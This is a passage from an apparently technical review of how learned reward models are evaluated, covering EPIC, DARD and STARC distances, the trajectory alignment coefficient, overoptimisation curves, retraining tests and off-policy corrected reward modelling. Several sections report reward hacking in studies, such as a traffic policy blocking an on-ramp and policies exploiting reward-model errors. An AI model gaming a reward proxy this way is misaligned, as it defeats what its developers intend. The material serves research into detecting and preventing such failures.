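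These figures depend heavily on the reward learned from comparisons, which was the only other reward that trained a clearly worse policy. DARD correctly ranked it last on the robot arm, but by a small margin (0.064 to 0.050), even though the policy trained on the next-worst reward earned two and a half times as much. DARD also works poorly when all the moves available from a state have similar rewards, because noise in the reward model then obscures the differences.

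EPIC sometimes works on learned rewards. Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, pretrained a robot arm on many skills, each with its own learned reward. For a new task, they picked the skill whose reward had the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward. On a pushing task, that skill scored 80.2 without further training, compared with 74.3 for the best of ten skills tried in the environment. To estimate the distance, they sampled states uniformly within the robot's workspace, and they warn that samples far from the training data can make the estimate less accurate.

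### What DARD assumes about the new domain

DARD's improvement depends on a transition model that stays accurate wherever the reward is used. Suppose a developer uses DARD to compare rewards in a maze and then moves a wall. The agent can now move through the wall's old position, but the comparison hardly covered the rewards for those moves. EPIC does cover them, which is why Wulfe and colleagues accept that its approach makes sense when the dynamics may change.

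Domain adaptation often involves this kind of change. The developer can recalculate DARD only if a transition model of the target domain exists. For a chatbot, that model would have to predict users' replies, and a new group of users may reply differently.

### STARC and its guarantees

Skalse and colleagues started from the guarantee they wanted. Their Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) distances have three steps: canonicalise, normalise and measure.

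The canonical form removes shaping and one other harmless difference. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, paying 0 for one and 2 for the other has the same effect on every policy's average return as paying 1 for both. One suitable form is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')] − V(s)

S' is the next state, and V(s) is the average return from state s under some fixed policy, such as a random one. The result measures how much better action a is than that policy's usual behaviour. In the two-room example, with a random policy, it is 0.5 for moves that end in room B and −0.5 for moves that end in room A, the same as EPIC's canonical form.

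The next step divides each canonical reward by a measure of its overall size, such as the square root of its sum of squares, so that scale doesn't matter. The last step measures the distance between the two scaled rewards.

To define the guarantee, suppose the learned reward rates policy B at least as highly as policy A. Switching from A to B may lose true reward. Regret here is that loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that

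regret ≤ U · d

for every such switch. It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such switch has a regret of L · d or more. With a sound distance, a small enough value rules out serious regret. With a complete one, a large value means that serious regret is possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both, provided the numbers of states and actions are finite.

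They also prove that EPIC is neither. This is consistent with EPIC's regret bound, which limits the loss relative to the overall size of the true reward, not to the amount that policies can gain or lose. Suppose impossible moves make up 90% of the coverage, and two canonical rewards agree on all of them, with a standard deviation of 10. On the possible moves, each reward is either 1 or −1, and the two always have opposite signs. Their correlation is 0.998 and their EPIC distance is only 0.03, yet the best policy for one is the worst for the other. EPIC's bound still holds because the large rewards on impossible moves make it very loose.

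Something similar could happen with text. A learned reward and the true reward may both score gibberish far below real answers. If the coverage includes much gibberish, their agreement on it could hide disagreements about the answers the policy will write.

The only result Skalse and colleagues prove about DARD is that it is not complete. Their counterexample is a loop of three states in which actions have no effect, with two rewards that are zero for every possible move but differ on impossible ones. These rewards can't lead to different behaviour, yet DARD gives them a positive distance. This is an extreme case, and DARD's lack of a proven upper bound on regret matters more in practice.

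### How well do STARC distances predict regret?

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measured size the same way, by summing squares. Summing absolute values instead raised the STARC figure to 0.873. The rewards were randomly generated, so the experiment doesn't test how well the distances work on the errors of a trained reward model.

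In a continuous robot-arm task, STARC distances had to be estimated from samples. The estimates ranked five hand-written rewards in the expected order, but they put a shaped copy of the true reward at a distance of 0.90 from the original, on a scale from 0 to 2, when the correct distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues think the noise in the samples added up. Such estimates can rank rewards but are not useful in a regret bound.

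The constant U can also be very large. Suppose a prompt has a million possible answers whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and a learned reward is perfect except that it scores the worst answer slightly above the best. This changes one score by about 10, while the overall size of the reward is √1,000,000 = 1,000, so the STARC distance is about 0.01. A policy optimized for this reward without a KL penalty would always write the worst answer, for a regret of 1. U must therefore be at least 100, and only distances well below 0.01 would guarantee anything. U could be even larger for language models, which have far more than a million possible answers.

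STARC depends on the dynamics too, but Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation. Their canonical form needs only sampled moves, which can come from the environment where the reward will be used. However, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that estimating V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which reward distances are meant to avoid.

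They are more concerned with cases where only a small share of moves has known rewards. In a 10 × 10 grid, an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves, but EPIC averages over at least 10,000. Their own distance adds more averages to the canonical form to handle missing moves. They mainly tested whether it could tell which agent a reward came from, which doesn't measure how good a policy the reward would train.

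### Ranking whole trajectories

EPIC, DARD and STARC all need numerical true rewards. The trajectory alignment coefficient needs only a ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank some trajectories, meaning complete runs of behaviour, and compare that order with the order of the returns under the reward being tested. If there are no ties,

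coefficient = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

In the driving example, the four outcomes are a safe trip, staying parked, a crash, and a gamble with a 10% chance of crashing. The reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. Their rankings match on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

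Without ties, the coefficient is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 70% becomes 0.40. It therefore has the same weaknesses as held-out accuracy. Shaping does not affect the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state, which for text means that they answer the same prompt.

The coefficient helps people choose rewards. In the study by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners compared pairs of reward functions for a small grid world and chose one from each pair. They picked the one that trained better policies 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient and 65% when they saw only the reward functions.

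Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had another 11 practitioners adjust a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise. Only five people worked without the coefficient, and their average and standard error match what one complete success and four complete failures would produce.

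*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the coefficient predicts which policy will be better. A language model wrote reward functions for a racing game, and a vision-language model compared the agents trained on them, giving 400 preferences. The researchers checked how often the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the preferred agent. The coefficient was comfortably better than guessing only when they calculated it from about 100 preferences or more. Even this may be optimistic, because those preferences were among the 400 used to test it. A developer with only a few dozen target labels might learn little from it.

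### Can the coefficient replace policy training?

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used the coefficient because training policies required too much computation. Their method learns rewards for setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and controlling vehicles on a motorway. They argue that the coefficient is also more informative, because it evaluates how a reward ranks all trajectories, while a policy shows only which trajectories the reward ranks highest. They also say they wanted rewards that express the right goal, whether or not those rewards are good for training.

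But optimisation depends on the top of the ranking. They used 500 trajectories, which form 124,750 pairs. A reward that put the worst trajectory first and ranked the other 499 correctly would get only 499 pairs wrong and have a coefficient of 0.992, but an optimiser choosing among the 500 would pick the worst. A reward that put the best trajectory first and the other 499 in reverse order would have a coefficient of −0.992, but the optimiser would pick the best.

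The coefficient also covers only the trajectories in the sample. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected theirs while training a policy on the true reward. That training did not favour behaviour that the learned reward overrates, so such behaviour could easily be missing from the sample, just as the flaw in the Mirage reward did not show up under expert coverage. In the tests with simulated human preferences, the researchers also used these trajectories to set up the simulated labeller, so those results are not fully independent of the test set.

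*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used trajectories encountered during training, which is a safer choice. It reported coefficients from −0.01 to 0.88 for five learning methods on three simulated movement tasks.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' argument is stronger when the domain changes, because the policy's first choice may no longer be available, as in Gleave and colleagues' example of outcomes A, B and C. The coefficient shows how the reward ranks the remaining outcomes, provided the sample includes outcomes that matter in the target domain. The coefficient is therefore a useful addition to policy training but a poor replacement for it.

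### Reward distances for language models

Researchers have rarely applied these distances to language reward models, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether the distances predict the quality of the resulting policies.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) comes closest. It tries to recover the reward behind a language model's behaviour and reports a score called STARC, but the name there stands for Scale and Translation Adjusted Reward Correlation. The score is the smallest average of

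(learned score − (a · true score + b))²

for any positive a and any b. This has neither the canonical form nor the normalisation of the original STARC. Multiplying the learned scores by 10 makes the result 100 times worse, even though the ranking is the same. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would get a near-perfect result, because a can be as close to zero as necessary. The researchers also fine-tuned language models on the recovered rewards and measured toxicity and refusals, which is a better test of what the rewards do.

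Studies are scarce, probably because EPIC is hard to apply to text. Human comparisons don't provide numerical true rewards or a shared scale across prompts, and the right coverage distribution changes as the policy changes.

Replacing EPIC with DARD or STARC would also make little difference for single answers. When nothing follows the answer, the canonical forms of DARD and STARC both reduce to the score minus the average score for that prompt, which is also the sensible version of EPIC for text. If all three use the same answers for the averages and the comparison, EPIC and DARD give the same distance, and STARC with sums of squares gives twice that distance. The three methods differ in long conversations, where each answer affects what the user says next.

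A developer with a gold model can therefore calculate one correlation and needn't worry much about which distance to use. Without a gold model, the developer can use only the trajectory alignment coefficient, which for single answers is held-out accuracy on a different scale.

| Distance | What it needs | What it ignores | What it guarantees | If the domain changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | True or gold rewards, including for impossible moves | Shaping, scale and dynamics | A limit on lost reward, relative to the size of the true reward | Still valid under new dynamics, but needs coverage of the target domain |
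| DARD | True or gold rewards and a transition model | Shaping, scale and most impossible moves | No proven limit on regret | Needs a transition model and coverage of the target domain |
| STARC | True or gold rewards, sampled moves and the value of a fixed policy | Shaping, scale and how an action's average reward is divided among next states | Upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, though the constants may be extreme | Needs new samples and values from the target domain |
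| Trajectory alignment coefficient | A human or true-reward ranking of trajectories with the same start | Shaping, scale and the size of gaps | No limit on regret | Needs trajectories and rankings from the target domain |

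## How is a reward model tested by training policies against it?

Testing a reward model by training policies doesn't require numerical true rewards, because people can compare the answers of two finished policies instead. In the retraining test, a developer freezes the reward model, trains a policy against it from scratch, and measures how good that policy really is. For a language model, "from scratch" means from a new copy of the starting policy, not from random parameters.

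To find out whether adaptation helped, the developer has to test the adapted reward model alongside the unadapted one:

1. Freeze both reward models. If one of them keeps learning from new labels during the test, those labels may explain a good result.
2. Train several policies against each reward model from different random seeds, using target-domain prompts that played no part in the adaptation.
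3. Save each policy at regular intervals, and record its KL divergence from the starting policy, its score from the reward model and its true quality.
4. Compare the two sets of policies at equal KL divergence, not after equal numbers of training steps. A reward model with widely spread scores moves a policy faster, so after 100 steps the two policies may have drifted very different distances.
5. Have people judge true quality, or use a model that had no part in training or adapting either reward model.

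An independent judge can still be wrong. Gao and colleagues used a small reward model to pick the best answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 sampled answers it picked a sponge, which is correct. From 30,000 it picked a wrong answer about potholes, yet the gold model scored that answer at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48. A judge that helped with the adaptation is even less reliable. If a teacher model wrote the pseudo-labels and also judged the policies, it would give higher scores to policies that matched its own biases.

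### The overoptimisation curve

An early example comes from Atari video games, where the game's own score serves as the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it, and Leike and colleagues reproduce the result. During training, the score the reward model gave the agent kept rising while the game score collapsed. The reward model came from the best of several runs, so an unlucky run doesn't explain the failure.

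Gao and colleagues turned this pattern into a curve that developers could fit and extrapolate. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. They found that

gold reward under best-of-n = d · (α − β · d)

gold reward under reinforcement learning = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

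Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the policy is no better than at the start. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so the decline is gentler. Gao and colleagues warn, however, that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy.

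The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it on new data up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could be optimised further against them before quality fell. The researchers interpret β mainly as the effect of responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and relate α to ordinary noise in the scores. Held-out accuracy is usually measured on responses close to the starting policy's, so it probably reflects α more than β.

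Gao and colleagues found that, across different KL penalties, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a penalty worked like stopping early. If that holds generally, one unpenalised run with regular checkpoints can trace the whole curve, but they caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A test on a small policy may still not predict the result for a larger one, because they compared only two sizes, and Razin and colleagues later found that the best reward model varied with the starting policy.

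*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. That quadratic has the same form as the best-of-n formula, so these data aren't enough to tell which formula is right.

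### How one measurement can hide a crossing

Adaptation might raise both α and β, making the reward model more accurate on ordinary target responses but easier to exploit on unusual ones. Suppose that under best-of-n the unadapted model has α = 0.7 and β = 0.14, and the adapted model has α = 1.0 and β = 0.30. At n = 16, the adapted model produces a higher gold reward than the unadapted model, 0.80 against 0.69. The two curves cross near n = 90, and at n = 1,000 the adapted model produces a lower gold reward, 0.66 against 0.87.

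As in the junk example, a test at only one of these levels would favour the model that is worse at the other. Testing at several levels would reveal this change in ranking. It would also show whether one model's lead is growing or shrinking, which gives some warning that the ranking may change beyond the last level tested.

Recent studies still tend to measure policies only once. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a small set of human critiques to train generative reward models to give better reasons for their verdicts. The best version of Gemma3-12B averaged 70.3% on seven accuracy benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for a version trained only on correct verdicts and 63.1% for the original model. The researchers then trained policies against four retrained versions for 100 steps of GRPO. The most accurate reward model produced the best policy on all three tests. On Arena-Hard, a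 set of difficult user requests, that policy scored 21.4, compared with 19.2 for the policy trained against the verdict-only version and 15.2 for the starting policy.

This supports accuracy as a guide, but only at one point in training. The policies trained against the other three reward models already scored about a point lower than the starting policy on a test of following precise instructions. That could be noise or the start of a decline, and later checkpoints would have helped show which. The comparison also doesn't include a policy trained against the original Gemma3-12B, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from retraining the reward model.

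### How much optimisation can the labels support?

Gao and colleagues found that more labelled comparisons led to better policies, but they found no neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

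Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits. A policy that has moved only a distance K from its start can't have become very selective, however much information it has. The labels also limit the policy, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about the others, so it can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 · log N) standard deviations above average, and setting N = 2pM gives the second limit.

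With 500 comparisons, the second limit takes over at a KL divergence of 6.9 if every labelled response is relevant to every prompt. If only one in a hundred is relevant, it takes over at 2.4, or about best-of-29. English labels may have little relevance to Korean prompts, making p low and the safe distance smaller. These figures aren't usable as KL limits, because the theory assumes that learning the quality of one answer gives no information about similar answers, whereas real reward models do generalise. The theory's more useful prediction is that the best achievable gain grows very slowly, as the square root of log M.

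To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each reward model reached at any n. For the smallest reward models, the predicted formula explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Growth proportional to log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, but growth proportional to √M explained only 80.3%. The predicted formula had a clearer advantage for the larger reward models.

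Their curve has no threshold, whereas Gao and colleagues saw almost no benefit from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Better pretrained reward models may explain the difference. The experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt throughout, so larger datasets covered more prompts, from 2 up to 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

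The practical advice is to allow more KL divergence when the reward model is trained on more labels. Aouad and colleagues tested this with best-of-n and by reweighting sampled responses. They left policy training and human preferences to future work. They also had to use the gold model to find each peak, which a developer in a new domain can't do.

### Rewards that fail to train a new policy

So far, each policy was trained against a reward model that was finished beforehand. In many systems, the reward model and the policy are trained together. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a reward model can produce a good policy during joint training and then fail to train another one. The AIRL rewards in the maze failed in the same way.

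In each cycle of their method, a policy called the sampler acts in a simulated environment, and a simulated labeller compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour. The reward model learns from these comparisons, and the sampler then trains on the updated reward. After the last cycle, they freeze the reward model and use it to train a new policy, the relearner, from random parameters. They then compare the true returns of the two policies.

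The first environment was HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running fast without wasting effort. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, for a total of between 1 million and 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. As the sampler trained longer, it performed better but the relearners performed worse.

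The number of labels was the same throughout, but the labelled behaviour differed. A sampler trained for 8 million steps performed well for most of that training, so nearly all its comparisons were between clips with high true reward. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range of true reward. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on the 8-million-step comparisons overfits to good behaviour and gives poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out behaving badly.

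This explanation applies only partly to language models, because a new policy usually starts as a copy of a competent assistant and already writes reasonable answers. But the reward model may still be unreliable on answers that the sampler had stopped writing by the time labelling was under way, and a new policy may write those answers again.

The second environment shows how the reward model's design matters. It is a 20 × 20 grid in which a wall with a two-cell gap separates an inside room from an outside one. The agent earns reward for staying inside. Each reward model learned from 2,500 comparisons. The sampler spent most of its time inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside. In a test with 20 seeds, some relearners trained on a single reward network did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero.

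The single networks sometimes gave high scores to places the sampler had hardly visited, and a new policy could find such a place and stay there. When the researchers instead averaged the scores of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The five networks made different mistakes in those places, so averaging reduced the falsely high scores. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so testing only the samplers would not have shown the benefit of averaging.

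Longer sampler training didn't harm relearners' performance in a simpler 10 × 10 grid, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to increase after 400,000 steps. All three environments have simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues warn that averaging several networks and training the sampler less may not solve the problem at larger scales.

Whether a failed retraining test matters depends on what the reward model is for. A developer who needs one policy for one environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward model. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting new feedback throughout training, so that people can correct the reward model's errors as the policy exposes them. Testing with a frozen reward model reveals little about a system that will always have such corrections. But an adapted reward model is usually meant to train later policies after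 the labels have run out, so the frozen test is the relevant one.

### Repaired rewards under longer training

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applies the retraining test to a case closer to domain adaptation. It uses comparisons to learn corrections to hand-written rewards that had led to bad policies. In traffic control, for example, the original reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the policy learned to block an on-ramp so that slower cars couldn't join the motorway.

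Each round of repair trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one trained to imitate human drivers. The correction is trained on these comparisons, with a penalty for changing the reward where the original already ranked a pair correctly.

The researchers then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies with three new seeds in traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. When trained for as long as during the repair, the new policies were nearly optimal in all three. With longer training, the traffic policies held steady or improved and the pandemic policies improved, but the insulin policies got worse.

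Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that it is probably best to train new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. A likely reason is that the comparisons only covered behaviour that policies reached within that time, so they couldn't correct errors that policies take longer to find. The insulin reward would have passed a test at the original length. The evidence that the other two rewards are safe is also limited, since it comes from three seeds and simulated labels.

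### What else affects the result?

A policy's quality depends on the optimiser as well as the reward. Leike and colleagues call the mismatch between the reward model and the reward the policy seems to optimise the reward-result gap, and they list sparse rewards, poor settings and insufficient exploration among its causes. Using the same optimiser for both reward models doesn't remove the problem, because its settings may suit one better than the other.

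In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) showed how large this effect can be. Their agent must find water in a small grid before it can eat, and its true performance is the number of steps it spends not hungry. They wrote 5,196 reward functions for this task, trained ten agents on each, and ranked the reward functions by the agents' true performance. They then changed a setting and ranked them again.

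| Change | Reward functions | Kendall's τ between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 5,196 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Learning rate | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C, a related algorithm | 107 | 0.25 |
| Other changes of algorithm | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A τ of 0.11 means the two rankings put only about 56% of pairs in the same order. One reward function averaged 232,055 points with one algorithm and 107 with another.

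These figures probably exaggerate the problem for reward models. Booth and colleagues added up performance throughout training, so a reward that led to slow learning ranked low even if the final policy was good. Changing the discount factor also changes which behaviour is best in the long run, so it is more than an optimiser setting. Random variation between agents would lower the correlations too, and the rewards were hand-written for one small task. Still, a developer should repeat the comparison with at least one other optimiser setting before crediting the adaptation. An experiment that changes only the reward model helps to separate its effect from the optimiser's.

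Repeated trials can introduce the same bias. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward for this task. Of these, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of those 22 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted under at least one of three standard algorithms. Similarly, someone who tries several adaptation methods and keeps the one with the best PPO result may be choosing the one that suits those PPO settings.

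Which of two reward estimates does better can also depend on the test environment. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give an example in which a robot vehicle weighs short paths against smooth ones, and compare two estimates of the user's priorities. With one destination, estimate A led to a path 0.08 points worse than the best, and estimate B to one 0.52 points worse. With another destination, A's path was 0.17 points worse than the best, and B's was the best possible. They also prove that a near-perfect result in one environment guarantees nothing about the worst case in another.

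In simulations with randomly chosen priorities, the correlation between results in training and test environments averaged 0.44 for robot navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for a robot serving drinks. The correlation was negative for some simulated users. A policy test on Korean tenancy questions may therefore reveal little about how the same reward model would perform on Korean tax questions.

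### Best-of-n or reinforcement learning?

Best-of-n is the cheaper test because it requires no training. The developer samples responses from the starting policy once, and every reward model can then score the same collection. That collection also gives the whole curve. If the developer ranks N responses to a prompt from the lowest score to the highest, the chance that the response at rank i would win a random batch of n is

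C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each response's true quality by this chance and adding up the results gives the expected quality at that n. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used an estimator of this kind, which is much less noisy than drawing new batches.

Aouad and colleagues also used the same responses to imitate reinforcement learning. They weighted each response by the exponential of its score, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. They found much the same pattern as with best-of-n. But reweighting can't produce a response that the starting policy never generated, and it leaves out the difficulties of training a real policy.

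The main limit on best-of-n is how far it can shift responses from the initial policy. Reaching a KL divergence of 8 takes about 8,100 responses per prompt, and reaching 20 would take more than a billion. Reinforcement learning can reach a divergence that large in an ordinary run, although some of it may have little to do with reward. It can also make a kind of response common even if it was very rare at the start.

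Best-of-n sampling takes less compute than PPO training, but it can't replace PPO as a test of a reward model. Malik and colleagues found that the three reward models that did best in best-of-16 sampling barely improved the policy under PPO. A developer who plans to use best-of-n can rely on a best-of-n test at the same n. One who plans to use PPO can treat a steep decline under best-of-n as a warning, but still needs PPO runs to know that a reward model works.

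### Spending 500 expert judgements

Suppose the developer can afford 500 judgements from Korean legal experts. Each judgement can go to a pair of ordinary target answers, to measure accuracy, or to a pair of answers from two optimised policies, one trained against each reward model. Either way the result is a proportion, with a standard error of

√(p · (1 − p) / m)

where p is the proportion and m the number of judgements. The table assumes an accuracy of 70% and a win rate of 50%, and the margin is 1.96 standard errors.

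| Use of the 500 judgements | Judgements per figure | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on target pairs | 500 | 2.0 points | ±4.0 |
| Win rate at one level of pressure | 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 |
| Win rate at two levels | 250 | 3.2 points | ±6.2 |
| Win rate at five levels | 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 |
| Accuracy, plus win rate at two levels | 100, then 200 each | 4.6, then 3.5 points | ±9.0, then ±6.9 |

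Spending the whole budget on target pairs won't distinguish two similar reward models. If they disagree on 20% of the pairs, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of 2.0 points, so models that score 70% and 73% could easily be equally accurate. A three-point gap would be statistically significant only with about 850 pairs.

Target pairs are also a poor way to find rare failures. In the junk example, only about 10 of 500 random pairs would contain a junk answer. Best-of-64 sampling with the adapted model picks a junk answer 47% of the time, so an expert who read ten of the chosen answers would have a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one junk answer.

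But the developer can reuse target pairs to test the next version of the reward model, whereas judgements of optimised answers apply only to the policies that wrote them. Those judgements also cannot be used to test accuracy. Each reward model will nearly always score its own policy's answer higher, so its accuracy on such pairs would just repeat its policy's win rate.

The plan in the last row is a reasonable compromise. One hundred target pairs are enough to show that a reward model with 70% accuracy isn't guessing. The remaining 400 judgements can compare the policies at the pressure the developer intends to use and at a higher one. That would detect a crossing in which the adapted model's policy goes from winning 60% of comparisons at the lower pressure to 40% at the higher one, but would probably miss a change from 54% to 46%.

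These margins don't include variation between training runs. If the win rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, using three seeds adds a standard error of 2.9 points, and the margin for 200 judgements grows from 6.9 to about 9 points. Only more training runs, not more judgements, can reduce this added error.

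## When a reward model is corrected for the policy's own drift, does the policy improve?

During training, a policy's responses move away from the ones people labelled, so a domain shift can occur even when the language and users stay the same. The target domain is the policy's current output, which changes with every update.

The direct remedy is to collect more labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes gathering comparisons of the policy's samples during training and periodically retraining the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank over successive rounds, but the improvement levelled off after about three.

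New labels cost money, so other researchers have tried to correct the reward model using only their original labels. Most report better policies, but their experiments rarely show that a more accurate reward model was the reason.

### Reweighting the original comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues call their method off-policy corrected reward modelling. It applies importance weighting with the policy's current output as the target domain. Each labelled pair gets the weight

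w = π(a|x) · π(b|x) / (π0(a|x) · π0(b|x))

where a and b are the two responses to prompt x, π is the current policy, and π0 is the starting policy that wrote them. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write a, and twice as likely to write b, the pair counts six times. The method needs no new responses or labels, only the probabilities that the current policy and the starting policy give to each old response.

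In the language-model experiments, PPO first trains the policy on 100,000 samples against an ordinary reward model. The researchers then calculate the weights, retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, and continue PPO against the new version. At each switch they also reset the optimiser and the value network, which is PPO's running estimate of expected reward. They change the reference point of the KL penalty too, so that it keeps the policy close to where it was at the switch instead of to the starting policy.

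The argument for weighting is that more data of the same kind can't fix the problem. With enough labelled pairs, ordinary training finds the reward model, among those the network can represent, that best fits the starting policy's responses. If none of these models matches human judgement exactly, the best one for those responses is usually not the best for a different set.

Suppose answer quality rises with length up to 100 words and then falls, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the starting policy mostly writes 60-word answers, the best line slopes upwards, however many such answers are added. PPO then pushes the policy towards 200 words, where the best line slopes downwards. Weighting makes the few long answers in the original data count for more, which can reverse the slope. As the number of pairs grows, the weighted estimate approaches the best fit on the current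 policy's responses, a property called consistency. With enough labels, a network flexible enough to learn the whole curve would not need weighting.

How many pairs this takes depends on W, the largest weight that any pair can have. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

4 · W · Rad + W · C · √(2 · ln(2/δ) / N)

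N is the number of labelled pairs, C is the largest possible loss on one pair, and Rad (the Rademacher complexity) measures how easily the network could fit random labels on N pairs. Both terms grow in proportion to W. With the 278,496 pairs in the experiments, a C of 2 and a δ of 5%, the second term alone is about 0.01 · W. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, so the bound is uninformative once W passes about 70.

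Real weights can be far larger than that, because the ratio is a product over every token (a word or part of a word). If the current policy makes each token in two 50-token answers 1.65 times as likely as before, the pair's weight is about e^50, or 5 followed by 21 zeros. That one pair would outweigh all the others combined. Even a small W would guarantee only that the reward model fits well, and Ackermann and colleagues note that training on corrected reward models does not necessarily produce the best policy.

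### Results on summaries and chat

Ackermann and colleagues used the gold-reward set-up. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series labelled pairs of responses generated by the starting policy and later evaluated the trained policies. The table gives the share of prompts on which this model scored the policy's response above a reference response from the dataset.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | PPO | Corrected, two rounds | Corrected, three rounds |
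|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO) | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The corrected method won every comparison with PPO or GRPO. In the summary task, two rounds with 200,000 training samples beat PPO with 300,000. Only the first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for two rounds and 1.7 for three. The other rows are single runs, so the gains of 2 to 4 points in chat are weak evidence. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, partly reflects a poor baseline. PPO scored 47.3% there, while the simpler method DPO scored 64.8%, slightly above two rounds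 of the corrected method.

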